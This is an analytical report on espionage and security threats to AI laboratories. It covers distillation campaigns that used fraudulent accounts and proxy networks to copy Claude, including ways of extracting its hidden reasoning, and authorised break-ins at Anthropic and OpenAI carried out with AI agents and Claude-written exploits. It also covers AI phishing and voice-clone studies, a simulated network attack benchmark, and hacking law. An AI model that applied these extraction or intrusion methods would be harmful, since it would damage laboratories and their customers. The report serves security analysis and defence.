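The strongest public evidence of American spying on a Chinese technology company comes from NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden. In 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported from these documents that the agency had broken into the servers of the telecommunications company Huawei. The American government replied that it does not pass intelligence to American companies to make them more competitive. That reply addresses the fear that stolen secrets will reach a competitor, but it does not rule out spying on a Chinese laboratory whose models interest the NSA for security reasons.

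Evidence about attacks on Chinese AI laboratories is much thinner. In January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming popular worldwide, DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed "large-scale malicious attacks". The Chinese security company QAX said that attempts to guess passwords had come from American internet addresses. An address shows only the location of the last computer the traffic passed through, and attackers often use hijacked machines. Much of the reported activity was an attempt to overload DeepSeek's service, which would disrupt it without stealing anything.

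The same week, Wiz, an American cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained users' chats and secret access keys. DeepSeek closed it within an hour of hearing from Wiz. Wiz's chief technology officer thought others had probably found it too, because it had been so easy to find.

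## Copying a model through customer accounts

American laboratories accuse several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling the laboratories' models without permission by collecting answers through customer accounts under false identities. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's usage logs.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to repair faulty programs better. It collects tens of thousands of them, perhaps from its own customers' conversations, and asks a stronger model to repair each one and explain its reasoning. It runs the repaired programs, discards the answers whose programs still fail, and trains its own model on the rest. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each word of a saved answer, given the words before it. After enough examples, the model solves similar problems in much the same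 way as the stronger model.

A laboratory that distils its own model can also use the extra information in the probabilities that the larger model gave to words it did not choose. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text. The most valuable text is often the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, because it shows the student model how to reach an answer, so laboratories often hide or summarise it. A company can also use the stronger model to grade answers from the company's own model, then train that model to produce more of the answers that scored well.

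Distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities. The weights, training code and original training data stay in the laboratory. The copying company still needs a capable model of its own to start from, and that model may remain weak on tasks that the saved answers did not cover. The laboratory can stop providing new answers, though it cannot recall those it has already given.

### What Anthropic found in its logs

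In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. A per-account limit strict enough to stop this copying would also stop many ordinary customers. Use varied widely between accounts, however. Anthropic said that Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

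The companies needed so many accounts partly because Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. They used proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, the network replaced it.

Anthropic looks for linked accounts by checking what they have in common. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The questions can also reveal that accounts are linked. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data.

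To work out who was using the linked accounts, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, information sent along with the requests and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. That is weak evidence by itself, since ordinary customers also want the newest model, but Anthropic matched the timing of the campaign to MiniMax's public product plans as well.

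In June, in a letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, of copying its model through customer accounts. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If every account was active throughout, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day.

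Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, names seven Chinese companies in its chapter on distillation and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so daily averages are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
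| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's new total is hard to reconcile with the June letter, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. If the letter counted everything up to 5 June, Alibaba must have averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day over the next eight weeks, when its daily peak was just under 3 million. That is possible, but Anthropic may instead have found more of the earlier traffic after it wrote the letter. Better detection may also account for part of the rise since February.

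Not every exchange is a training example, either. Alibaba also used Claude for help with its own AI research, and Zhipu used it to tidy up reasoning it had already collected. The totals depend, too, on how well Anthropic separated one company's requests from another's, because some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account, and showed customers Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Moonshot also allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Claude normally returns only a coded reference to its full reasoning, but Anthropic says both companies found a way to make Claude turn the reference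 back into text.

Confidential material from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers therefore ended up with an American company. Anthropic says that one user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another user, who was working with data from an agency of the Russian defence ministry, exposed valid passwords for a government database.

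The last two cases show that an accused firm may have little need for accounts of its own. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors whose services had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the customers' exchanges with those models. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because MiniMax could have resold access just to make money.

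### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's September list of accused companies includes all of these except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies alleged that the six had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

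The advisory extends the accusation beyond Anthropic's customers, and intelligence agencies may have evidence that no laboratory has. But the advisory is not wholly independent of the laboratories. Its account of MiniMax switching models within 24 hours matches what Anthropic published in February, and the agencies also cite companies' disclosures about proxy networks.

According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign had helped train its V3 and R1 models, and that it had targeted models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of Claude. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those targeted models existed, so their answers could have helped only with later versions of DeepSeek's models.

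The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not offer an independent calculation of the true cost.

The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not claim that the government directed them. If the government had closely controlled the campaigns, it would presumably have objected to sending its own military's surveillance data to Anthropic.

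### Countermeasures

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can close a whole group of accounts at once. It has built programs, called classifiers, that sort requests into likely distillation and normal use. It can demand proof of identity from suspicious customers. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had often exploited.

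Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude summarises its reasoning before responding, so a saved transcript omits much of it. People often edit the earlier parts of a conversation to get the model to reveal its reasoning, so with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from doing this.

None of this has stopped determined distillers. Anthropic says that one company tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. When Anthropic closed one of Alibaba's pools of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Closing accounts would do even less against a buyer like SenseTime, whose transcripts come from real people asking real questions.

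A defence can also divert copying to other models, including those of other laboratories. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's best model. Laboratories therefore gain from warning each other. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, though Anthropic thinks competition law makes this harder than it should be. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, is still pessimistic about defeating the trade.

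The agencies suggested watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. More controversially, they recommended that laboratories give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A distiller who knew would switch accounts. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

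Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct decisions. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of distillers but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of other customers. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and about 500 innocent customers. These figures are invented, and a laboratory that looks at groups of accounts should do better. Still, the example suggests that a laboratory should reserve secret degradation for cases in which it has much more evidence than a classifier's flag.

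### Attack or breach of contract

American laboratories call this an attack. Critics reply that distillation is common practice and that a company which trains on answers it paid for has at most broken the seller's terms. Which description fits depends largely on the conduct. Asking a model questions and learning from the answers does not harm anyone's computer. But Anthropic also describes stolen credit cards and access keys belonging to legitimate customers, and those customers are victims whatever the thief does with the answers. Anthropic says that proxy services often use such keys, but it does not say that each accused company stole them or knew where its access came from.

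Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls did not cover covert distillation.

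The accused companies have said little. None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's request for comment, and the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a longer reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list three months later. Tian said that distillation is widespread in the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is widespread and legitimate in itself, so his first point does not answer the allegation of fake accounts.

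Anthropic has a weaker moral case against others who train on Claude's answers because it trained Claude on other people's work without a licence. Music publishers are suing it for copying song lyrics to train Claude, and in one of the claims they seek over $3 billion for more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic says this was fair use. The dispute doesn't affect whether Anthropic's logs are accurate.

### How much of China's progress it explains

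Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. This claim helps its campaign for controls on chip exports to China, because China's progress might otherwise suggest that the controls do not work. According to Just Security, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, called distillation part of the reason for China's rapid progress. His claim is more modest and easier to accept, since companies would be unlikely to go to this trouble if they gained nothing from it.

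The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit. A company distils after a model's main training, when far fewer examples can make a difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account could therefore have helped it, even though large models are trained on trillions of words. In January 2025 DeepSeek described improving several small models with about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own R1. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could supply many times that number, even if it discarded most of them. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but its report includes no results that others could check.

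The performance of Chinese models is ambiguous evidence of copying. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model trailed the best models by about three to six months, Lawfare reports. That lag could come from copying rivals or from working independently with fewer chips. Kratsios argued in an April memo, described by ASIS International, that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on selected tests. If the similarity is mostly superficial, distillation explains the test scores better than it explains real progress, and the copied models are less of a threat than American officials suggest.

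Outside researchers can do little to establish whether the accused companies trained their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic published totals and selected examples, but not the logs, which contain its customers' private conversations. Researchers can check whether a Chinese model uses phrases typical of Claude, or ask the model its name, but text written by Claude is widespread online and the model may have learned from that instead. The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with the disputed answers and once without, and only the accused companies could do that.

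Outsiders have a better chance of checking the claim that Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi models, so a customer who kept the answers from those days could ask the downloaded version the same questions and compare its answers.

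## Authorised break-ins and experiments

Companies sometimes invite outsiders to attack their systems, so that a friendly hacker finds a weakness before an enemy does. Many do this through a bug bounty, a programme that pays researchers for reporting security flaws and sets rules on which systems they may attack and what they must disclose. The same break-in without permission could be a crime. The results are easier to check than most claims about espionage, because the attackers describe what they did and the company can compare their account with its own records.

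Two such break-ins, at OpenAI and Anthropic, became public in September and October 2026.

### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Cathedral is an American cybersecurity start-up whose founders used to work for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In early October 2026 it reported through Anthropic's bug bounty that its AI agents had got into the company's internal systems. The Washington Post published the story on 26 October, according to the Bulgarian report *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* in 24 Chasa.

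According to Inc. Russia's summary of Cathedral's account, the agents needed less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and messages on Slack, the chat service where Anthropic's staff discussed its most advanced models. They got in through flaws in sales and administration software that Anthropic and many other companies buy. Cathedral also alerted the software's makers, and nobody has published the products' names.

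Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners, along with basic account records. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' messages, Claude's answers, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said it had found no sign of anyone else using the flaws. It switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed the repairs, and informed federal officials, as UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports.

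These accounts are compatible on the main facts. Their largest gap is the content of the Slack messages. Outsiders who haven't seen the messages cannot tell whether they contained a valuable algorithmic insight or nothing a competitor could use. The test therefore proves that a route to staff conversations existed, but provides no evidence of a route to the weights.

Most retellings present the break-in as AI succeeding where people had failed. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days without success, and that the company then deployed its agents. Anthropic, however, said that Cathedral spent several days trying to get into Anthropic's own software and then moved on to the third-party tools. Both accounts may be true, but if Cathedral changed its target at the same time as its method, the agents may have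 succeeded because the new target was easier. A fair comparison would have given people and agents the same software and the same amount of time, and Cathedral has not reported making one.

The 12-hour figure also excludes the preceding days, when Cathedral's staff presumably learned something about Anthropic's systems. Playtech's Romanian article *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* points out that the published details do not show how much the agents did without human help. By Anthropic's account, its own software withstood several days of attempts by a capable team, which is modest evidence in the company's favour.

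Anthropic said its monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that it had cut off access the same day. The word "some" implies that other activity raised no alarm. Anthropic did not say how long the agents had been inside before the first alert, so it is unclear how much a thief could have taken in that time. Cutting off access within a day would probably be too late to protect chat messages or a list of salaries.

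Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral wrote in its report that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. That does not answer the complaint about disclosure, because a tester can read very little data and still not report everything it did. If Anthropic is right, it could not rely on Cathedral's account and had to work out from its own logs which systems to examine. TechRadar did not know whether Anthropic would pay a reward.

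Both companies had a commercial interest in how the public understood the test. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and recently signed contracts with three federal agencies. Investors value it at $1.4 billion. Its co-founder Gavin Kliger was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer, and a person close to the company says he took part in discussions there about what would happen if a foreign state got access to a leading laboratory's research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*, a Turkish report, says the news broke hours after Anthropic filed its prospectus.

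An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that "if a bunch of kids who have just started a company can do this", the Chinese might not be far behind. The description is unfair to Cathedral, which has raised $160 million and employs experienced people, but the inference is sound. A few days' work by a small professional team is closer to OC2 than to OC3 on RAND's scale, and the leading states can mount much larger operations. But the ability to repeat Cathedral's test is not evidence that China has done so.

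Alex Stamos, who runs information security at the AI start-up Cognition, called Cathedral's findings serious. His judgement deserves more weight than most because he had examined the findings. He said that the whole industry struggles with the connections between outside applications and a company's own systems, and that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers better.

Other specialists thought the use of AI was the least interesting part. TRT Haber reports that security researchers saw a lapse in basic cyber hygiene rather than a sophisticated AI attack. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told TechRadar that the agents got in "the same way attackers get into everyone else, through the vendors". But if ordinary flaws in common software are enough to get in, an attacker benefits most from a cheap way to check many products quickly, and agents may provide one.

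Darin Fredde of Ridge Security gave Anthropic credit for its response but wanted someone independent to verify that the routes were closed. Anthropic had waited for its suppliers' confirmation, and a supplier is not the most neutral judge of its own repair. Heath Mullins of ExtraHop addressed the consequences for customers, arguing that so many businesses now depend on a handful of AI providers that a break-in at one of them can become a supply-chain problem for all the others. Krell, Fredde and Mullins all work for security companies.

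### Hacktron and the 72 hours at OpenAI

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that researchers had used Claude to hack ChatGPT in under 72 hours. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) traces the claim to a blog post by Hacktron AI, a company that tests software for security flaws. The version in the headlines is wrong on one point and understates another.

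Hacktron's researchers got into some OpenAI employees' accounts on ChatGPT and on Codex, the company's programming agent. They did not take control of ChatGPT itself. Hacktron says the 72 hours ran "from initial discovery to access to OpenAI repo", meaning a repository, or store, of the company's private code. The figure therefore leaves out the time the researchers spent looking for the first flaw. The period ended when they reached the code, which is deeper inside the company than the accounts.

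OpenAI confirmed the case to the news agency AFP and thanked the researchers, according to Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri*. It also paid them $6,500. The break-in is therefore well established, although its timing rests on Hacktron's account.

Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that researchers broke into OpenAI on 25 July as part of the company's bug bounty. They started with a flaw in OpenAI's community forum, which runs on another company's software. (The staff forum that someone broke into in 2023 is a different system.) A second flaw, in the login system that the forum shared with other OpenAI services, let them take over employees' accounts. One employee had connected Codex to the company's code, and the researchers used that connection to propose a harmless change, to prove they had access. They then stopped. They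 say they did not study or download the source code.

A company normally requires someone to approve a proposed change before it becomes part of the software, so the researchers did not show that they could have altered OpenAI's products. They did show that a flaw in a forum could lead to access that would be useful for sabotage. ChatGPT and Codex users can also connect their accounts to email and Slack, and Hacktron believes it could in theory have reached an enormous amount of data. Because the researchers stopped, nobody knows how much of that data the employees' permissions would have let them reach. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the route led to model weights.

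Claude did less of this work than the headlines imply. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers found that the forum used an outdated component and asked Claude to write a program to exploit it. They then delivered the program and did the remaining steps by hand. They also used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions that Anthropic provides to authorised security researchers, so an ordinary subscriber might not have got the same help.

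The researchers tried two Anthropic models on the same problem. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, failed. Hacktron says Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, produced a working attack in about three hours. One failure and one success are a small sample, and the researchers may have given better instructions the second time. But the comparison suggests that models can quickly become able to do a task they had failed at. A company that learned in June that AI could not exploit a certain flaw would have been wrong to rely on that in August.

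OpenAI repaired its part of the problem within about 14 hours of the report. It reduced what a forum login could access and ended the affected sessions, according to India TV's *How 3 Indian-origin researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI systems*. The reward covered only the flaws in OpenAI's own systems, because the forum software was outside the programme's scope. This limit was practical, since OpenAI cannot repair another company's code, but attackers can start wherever the defences are weakest. A bug bounty that pays nothing for flaws in outside software gives honest researchers less reason than thieves to look for them.

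### From two successes to a success rate

Each test proves that a route existed on a particular day, but not how likely another attacker was to find it, because the number of failed attempts is unknown. If 200 teams of similar skill had tried to break into the two companies that year and only these two had succeeded, the success rate would be 1 per cent; if only four had tried, it would be 50 per cent. The public reports would be the same in either case, since researchers who find nothing seldom announce it.

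Authorised testers also behave differently from spies. They stop once they have proved their point, so it is unclear whether they could have got further, and the company looks safer than it may be. But testers lose little if they trigger an alarm, whereas a spy may lose a route that took months to prepare. Spies therefore have to work more slowly and carefully, and a break-in that took testers 12 hours could take a spy much longer.

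Both teams first gained access through another company's software. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but the people who used Claude Mythos without permission in April also got in through an outside firm. These cases suggest that examining only a laboratory's own code would miss many weaknesses.

### Phishing experiments

Experiments on deception can measure a success rate, because the researchers know how many people they tried to fool. Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, sent its customers' employees messages written by its AI agent and messages written by human experts. In 2023 the AI's messages fooled 31 per cent fewer people than the experts' messages did. By March 2025 the AI's messages fooled 24 per cent more.

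These differences are relative, and in the 2025 comparison fewer than 3 per cent of recipients fell for either kind of message. Like laboratory staff, the participants received the messages at work and had training in spotting them. However, Hoxhunt sells that training and benefits if companies worry about AI.

A low rate can still be enough for an attacker. If 2 per cent of 2,000 employees enter their password on a false page, the attacker has 40 passwords and may need only one. But if the company also requires a login device that does not work on false pages, all 40 would be useless. A phishing experiment that counts clicks therefore overstates how many accounts a well-protected laboratory would lose.

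The subject of a phishing message may matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes ten simulated phishing campaigns sent over eight months to about 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The least successful message, about an email password, fooled under 2 per cent of recipients, while one about the holiday policy fooled about 31 per cent. Training reduced the failure rate by less than two percentage points. The study did not test AI-written messages, but the gap between its best and worst subjects was far wider than the gap between Hoxhunt's AI and its experts. If AI helps attackers, it may do so mainly by finding a subject that suits each target.

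An earlier trial, run by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues in 2024, tested this kind of tailoring on 101 participants, recruited largely around universities and divided into four groups. For one group, an AI system searched the internet for information about each person and wrote them a personal phishing message, and 54 per cent clicked. Messages written by human experts also had a click rate of 54 per cent, and AI messages that people had checked and improved had a rate of 56 per cent. In the control group, which received ordinary, untargeted phishing, 12 per cent clicked.

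The trial's best-known result, the contrast between 12 and 54 per cent, shows the advantage of personal messages over generic ones. The fair test of the AI is the comparison with human experts, whom it equalled. Since an expert has to research every target separately and the AI did it automatically, the trial mainly showed that AI reduces the human work required. With about 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference between the AI and the experts.

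In 2025 Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written messages on 108 older volunteers and fooled 11 per cent of them. They were studying fraud against the elderly, and retired volunteers are a poor guide to how engineers at a laboratory would respond.

None of these studies recruited AI laboratory staff, and it is unclear whether they are easier or harder to deceive. They know what language models can write, but many publish papers, speak at conferences and discuss their work on social media, which gives an attacker plenty of material for a personalised message. They also receive genuine messages from strangers about their research, so an unexpected invitation does not stand out.

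### Cloned voices

An attacker can also telephone and imitate somebody the employee trusts. Software can copy a voice from a short recording, such as a clip of a public talk. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified cloned voices as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance.

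The participants listened to recordings of strangers. An engineer who gets a call that seems to come from her manager knows how he usually talks and can ask a question that an impostor could not answer. But nobody has told her to listen for a fake. The experiment shows that a voice alone is poor proof of identity, though it did not measure how many people would give a caller their password.

Figueiredo and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring this in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (vishing is phishing by telephone). They built an AI caller and tested it on 240 paid participants, who played employees protecting an invented company's secrets. About half gave a secret away, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. The participants had nothing real to lose, so they were probably less careful than employees whose jobs were at stake. The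 caller also did not imitate anyone they knew, and a familiar voice might have been more persuasive.

### A simulated attack on a company network

To measure how well AI models handle the stages of an attack that come after getting someone's password, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built an imitation company network with deliberate weaknesses. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. AISI has estimated that a human expert would need 14 to 20 hours. Because every model attacks the same network, the results are easier to compare than those of real break-ins.

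In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI reported that GPT-4o, a model from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same computing budget. Giving models ten times as much computing improved their results by up to 59 per cent. An attacker can therefore gain some capability by buying more computing, without any more skill, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing the computing budget.

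No model finished all 32 steps until April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version finished in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the newer version is more capable. If both versions had a 45 per cent chance of finishing on each attempt, their results would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

Even a real doubling could come from a small improvement at each step. A model that succeeds at each step 96.3 per cent of the time will finish all 32 steps about 30 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds 98.4 per cent of the time will finish about 60 per cent of the time. This calculation wrongly assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but it explains why models can improve gradually for years and then begin to complete whole attacks within a few months.

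The simulation has no defenders to watch for suspicious activity or disconnect the attacker, and the model is not penalised for triggering an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The lack of defenders matters a good deal when applying the result to a laboratory, because Anthropic noticed some of what Cathedral's agents were doing.

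The simulation may also understate the danger, because models have improved since May. Hacktron's experience with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 concerned a single flaw, and success on one step does not imply success on all 32. But the flaw was in a real company's system, and the model that succeeded did not exist when AISI obtained its May result.

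## National law on hacking a foreign company

Hacking an AI laboratory is a crime in every country that has a leading one, and it makes little difference whether the laboratory is foreign. An attacker often breaks the laws of several countries, and any of them may prosecute him. But they may be unable to catch him, and if he works for a government, the victim can rarely sue that government.

### One intrusion, three countries

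Suppose a programmer in Shanghai, acting on his own, tricks an employee of a San Francisco laboratory into giving him her password. He uses it to copy a model's weights from servers that the laboratory rents in Dublin.

China, the United States and Ireland each prohibit unauthorised access to computers, so the hacker has committed an offence in all three countries. American and Chinese law also make it a crime to steal a trade secret.

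The programmer was in China, the servers were in Ireland, and he deceived someone in California to steal from an American company. Courts in China, Ireland and the United States can all claim jurisdiction, the authority to try a case. No general rule decides which country prosecutes first. Governments negotiate, and the one that has the suspect in custody has the advantage.

Evidence is harder to get. The laboratory can give its own logs to the FBI, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order an American cloud company to produce data it stores abroad. The Irish police can secure the rented servers. But the best evidence is probably on a laptop in Shanghai. The United States and China have a legal assistance agreement, but it lets either side refuse a request that would harm its essential interests. A 2018 Chinese law also forbids people and companies in China from giving evidence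 to foreign criminal investigators without official approval.

The programmer cannot be extradited, or handed to another country for trial, while he stays in China, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States and Chinese law forbids extraditing citizens. He risks extradition if he travels to a country that has a treaty with the United States. A court there would normally check that his conduct was a crime in both countries. Hacking usually passes this test, which is called dual criminality.

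China could try the hacker itself, because he broke Chinese law while in China. Whether it would prosecute him for hacking an American laboratory depends more on politics than on the statute.

The laboratory can also bring a civil claim in California, without waiting for a prosecutor. If the programmer ignores it, the court can give judgment in his absence, but the laboratory has to find something he owns in a country that will enforce the judgment. A claim is more useful against a company that builds a product on the stolen weights and wants American customers. The US International Trade Commission can block imports made with stolen secrets. It could block chips but not a downloadable model, because an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet.

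### What American law covers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The maximum for a first offence is one year in prison, or five if the attacker acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Model weights are easily worth more than that. Deliberate damage carries up to ten years.

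The CFAA protects any computer used in or affecting American interstate or foreign commerce, which includes practically every internet-connected computer in the United States. Since 2001 the definition has expressly included computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. Servers in Dublin qualify if an American company runs its business on them. The victim does not have to be American, so a Chinese laboratory's servers in Hangzhou probably qualify too if American customers use its models.

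The CFAA does not prohibit "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement or intelligence agencies. An NSA employee who breaks into a Chinese laboratory's computers under valid orders therefore does not violate the CFAA, but the exception does not protect her in a Chinese court.

The CFAA works poorly against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may open a file does not exceed his authorised access by opening it for an improper purpose. An engineer who copies documents that his job lets him read has therefore probably not violated the CFAA.

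Prosecutors can instead use the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, under which they charged Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. One of its two offences, trade secret theft, requires that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. It carries up to ten years in prison. The other, economic espionage, requires a link to a foreign government and carries up to 15 years.

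The act covers conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if an act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. It covers the Shanghai programmer because he deceived an employee in San Francisco. If he had used the password of a contractor in Dublin without touching anything in the United States, the CFAA would still apply, but prosecutors would struggle to charge him with trade secret theft. This act too exempts activity by American government bodies that is otherwise lawful.

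The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a stolen trade secret sue in federal court. The court can forbid the use of the secret, award damages and, for wilful and malicious theft, add up to twice that amount. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied the rule on conduct abroad to these civil claims, in Motorola Solutions' suit against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker. Hytera had promoted radios containing stolen code at American trade fairs, and the court allowed damages for worldwide sales. By the same reasoning, a developer that used a stolen method to train a model in China and marketed the model to Americans could owe damages on its worldwide sales.

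The federal wiretap law prohibits intercepting conversations and messages without permission, and violations carry up to five years in prison. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer who denies hiding a recorder in a conference room, faces a charge of this kind. The federal statute allows people to record conversations they take part in, unless they do it to commit a crime or a civil wrong, so it matters that prosecutors say he had no permission to attend the meetings. Interception means capturing a message while it is being sent, so the law does not normally cover a thief who copies last year's chat messages from a server. Other laws, including the CFAA, cover stored messages. American courts have generally held that the wiretap law does not apply abroad, so it would not cover a recorder hidden in a laboratory in Beijing.

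### British, European and Chinese law

| | Unauthorised access | Theft of trade secrets | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Up to 2 years in prison, more if the attacker intends a further serious crime or impairs a system | No general offence; up to 14 years if the theft is for a foreign power | The attacker or the computer was in the UK, or a British citizen did it abroad and it is a crime there too |
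| European Union | Member states must provide a maximum of at least 2 years for intentional access that breaches a security measure, except in minor cases | No EU-wide offence; a 2016 directive gives owners civil claims | The attacker or the computer was in the member state, or its citizen did it where it is also a crime |
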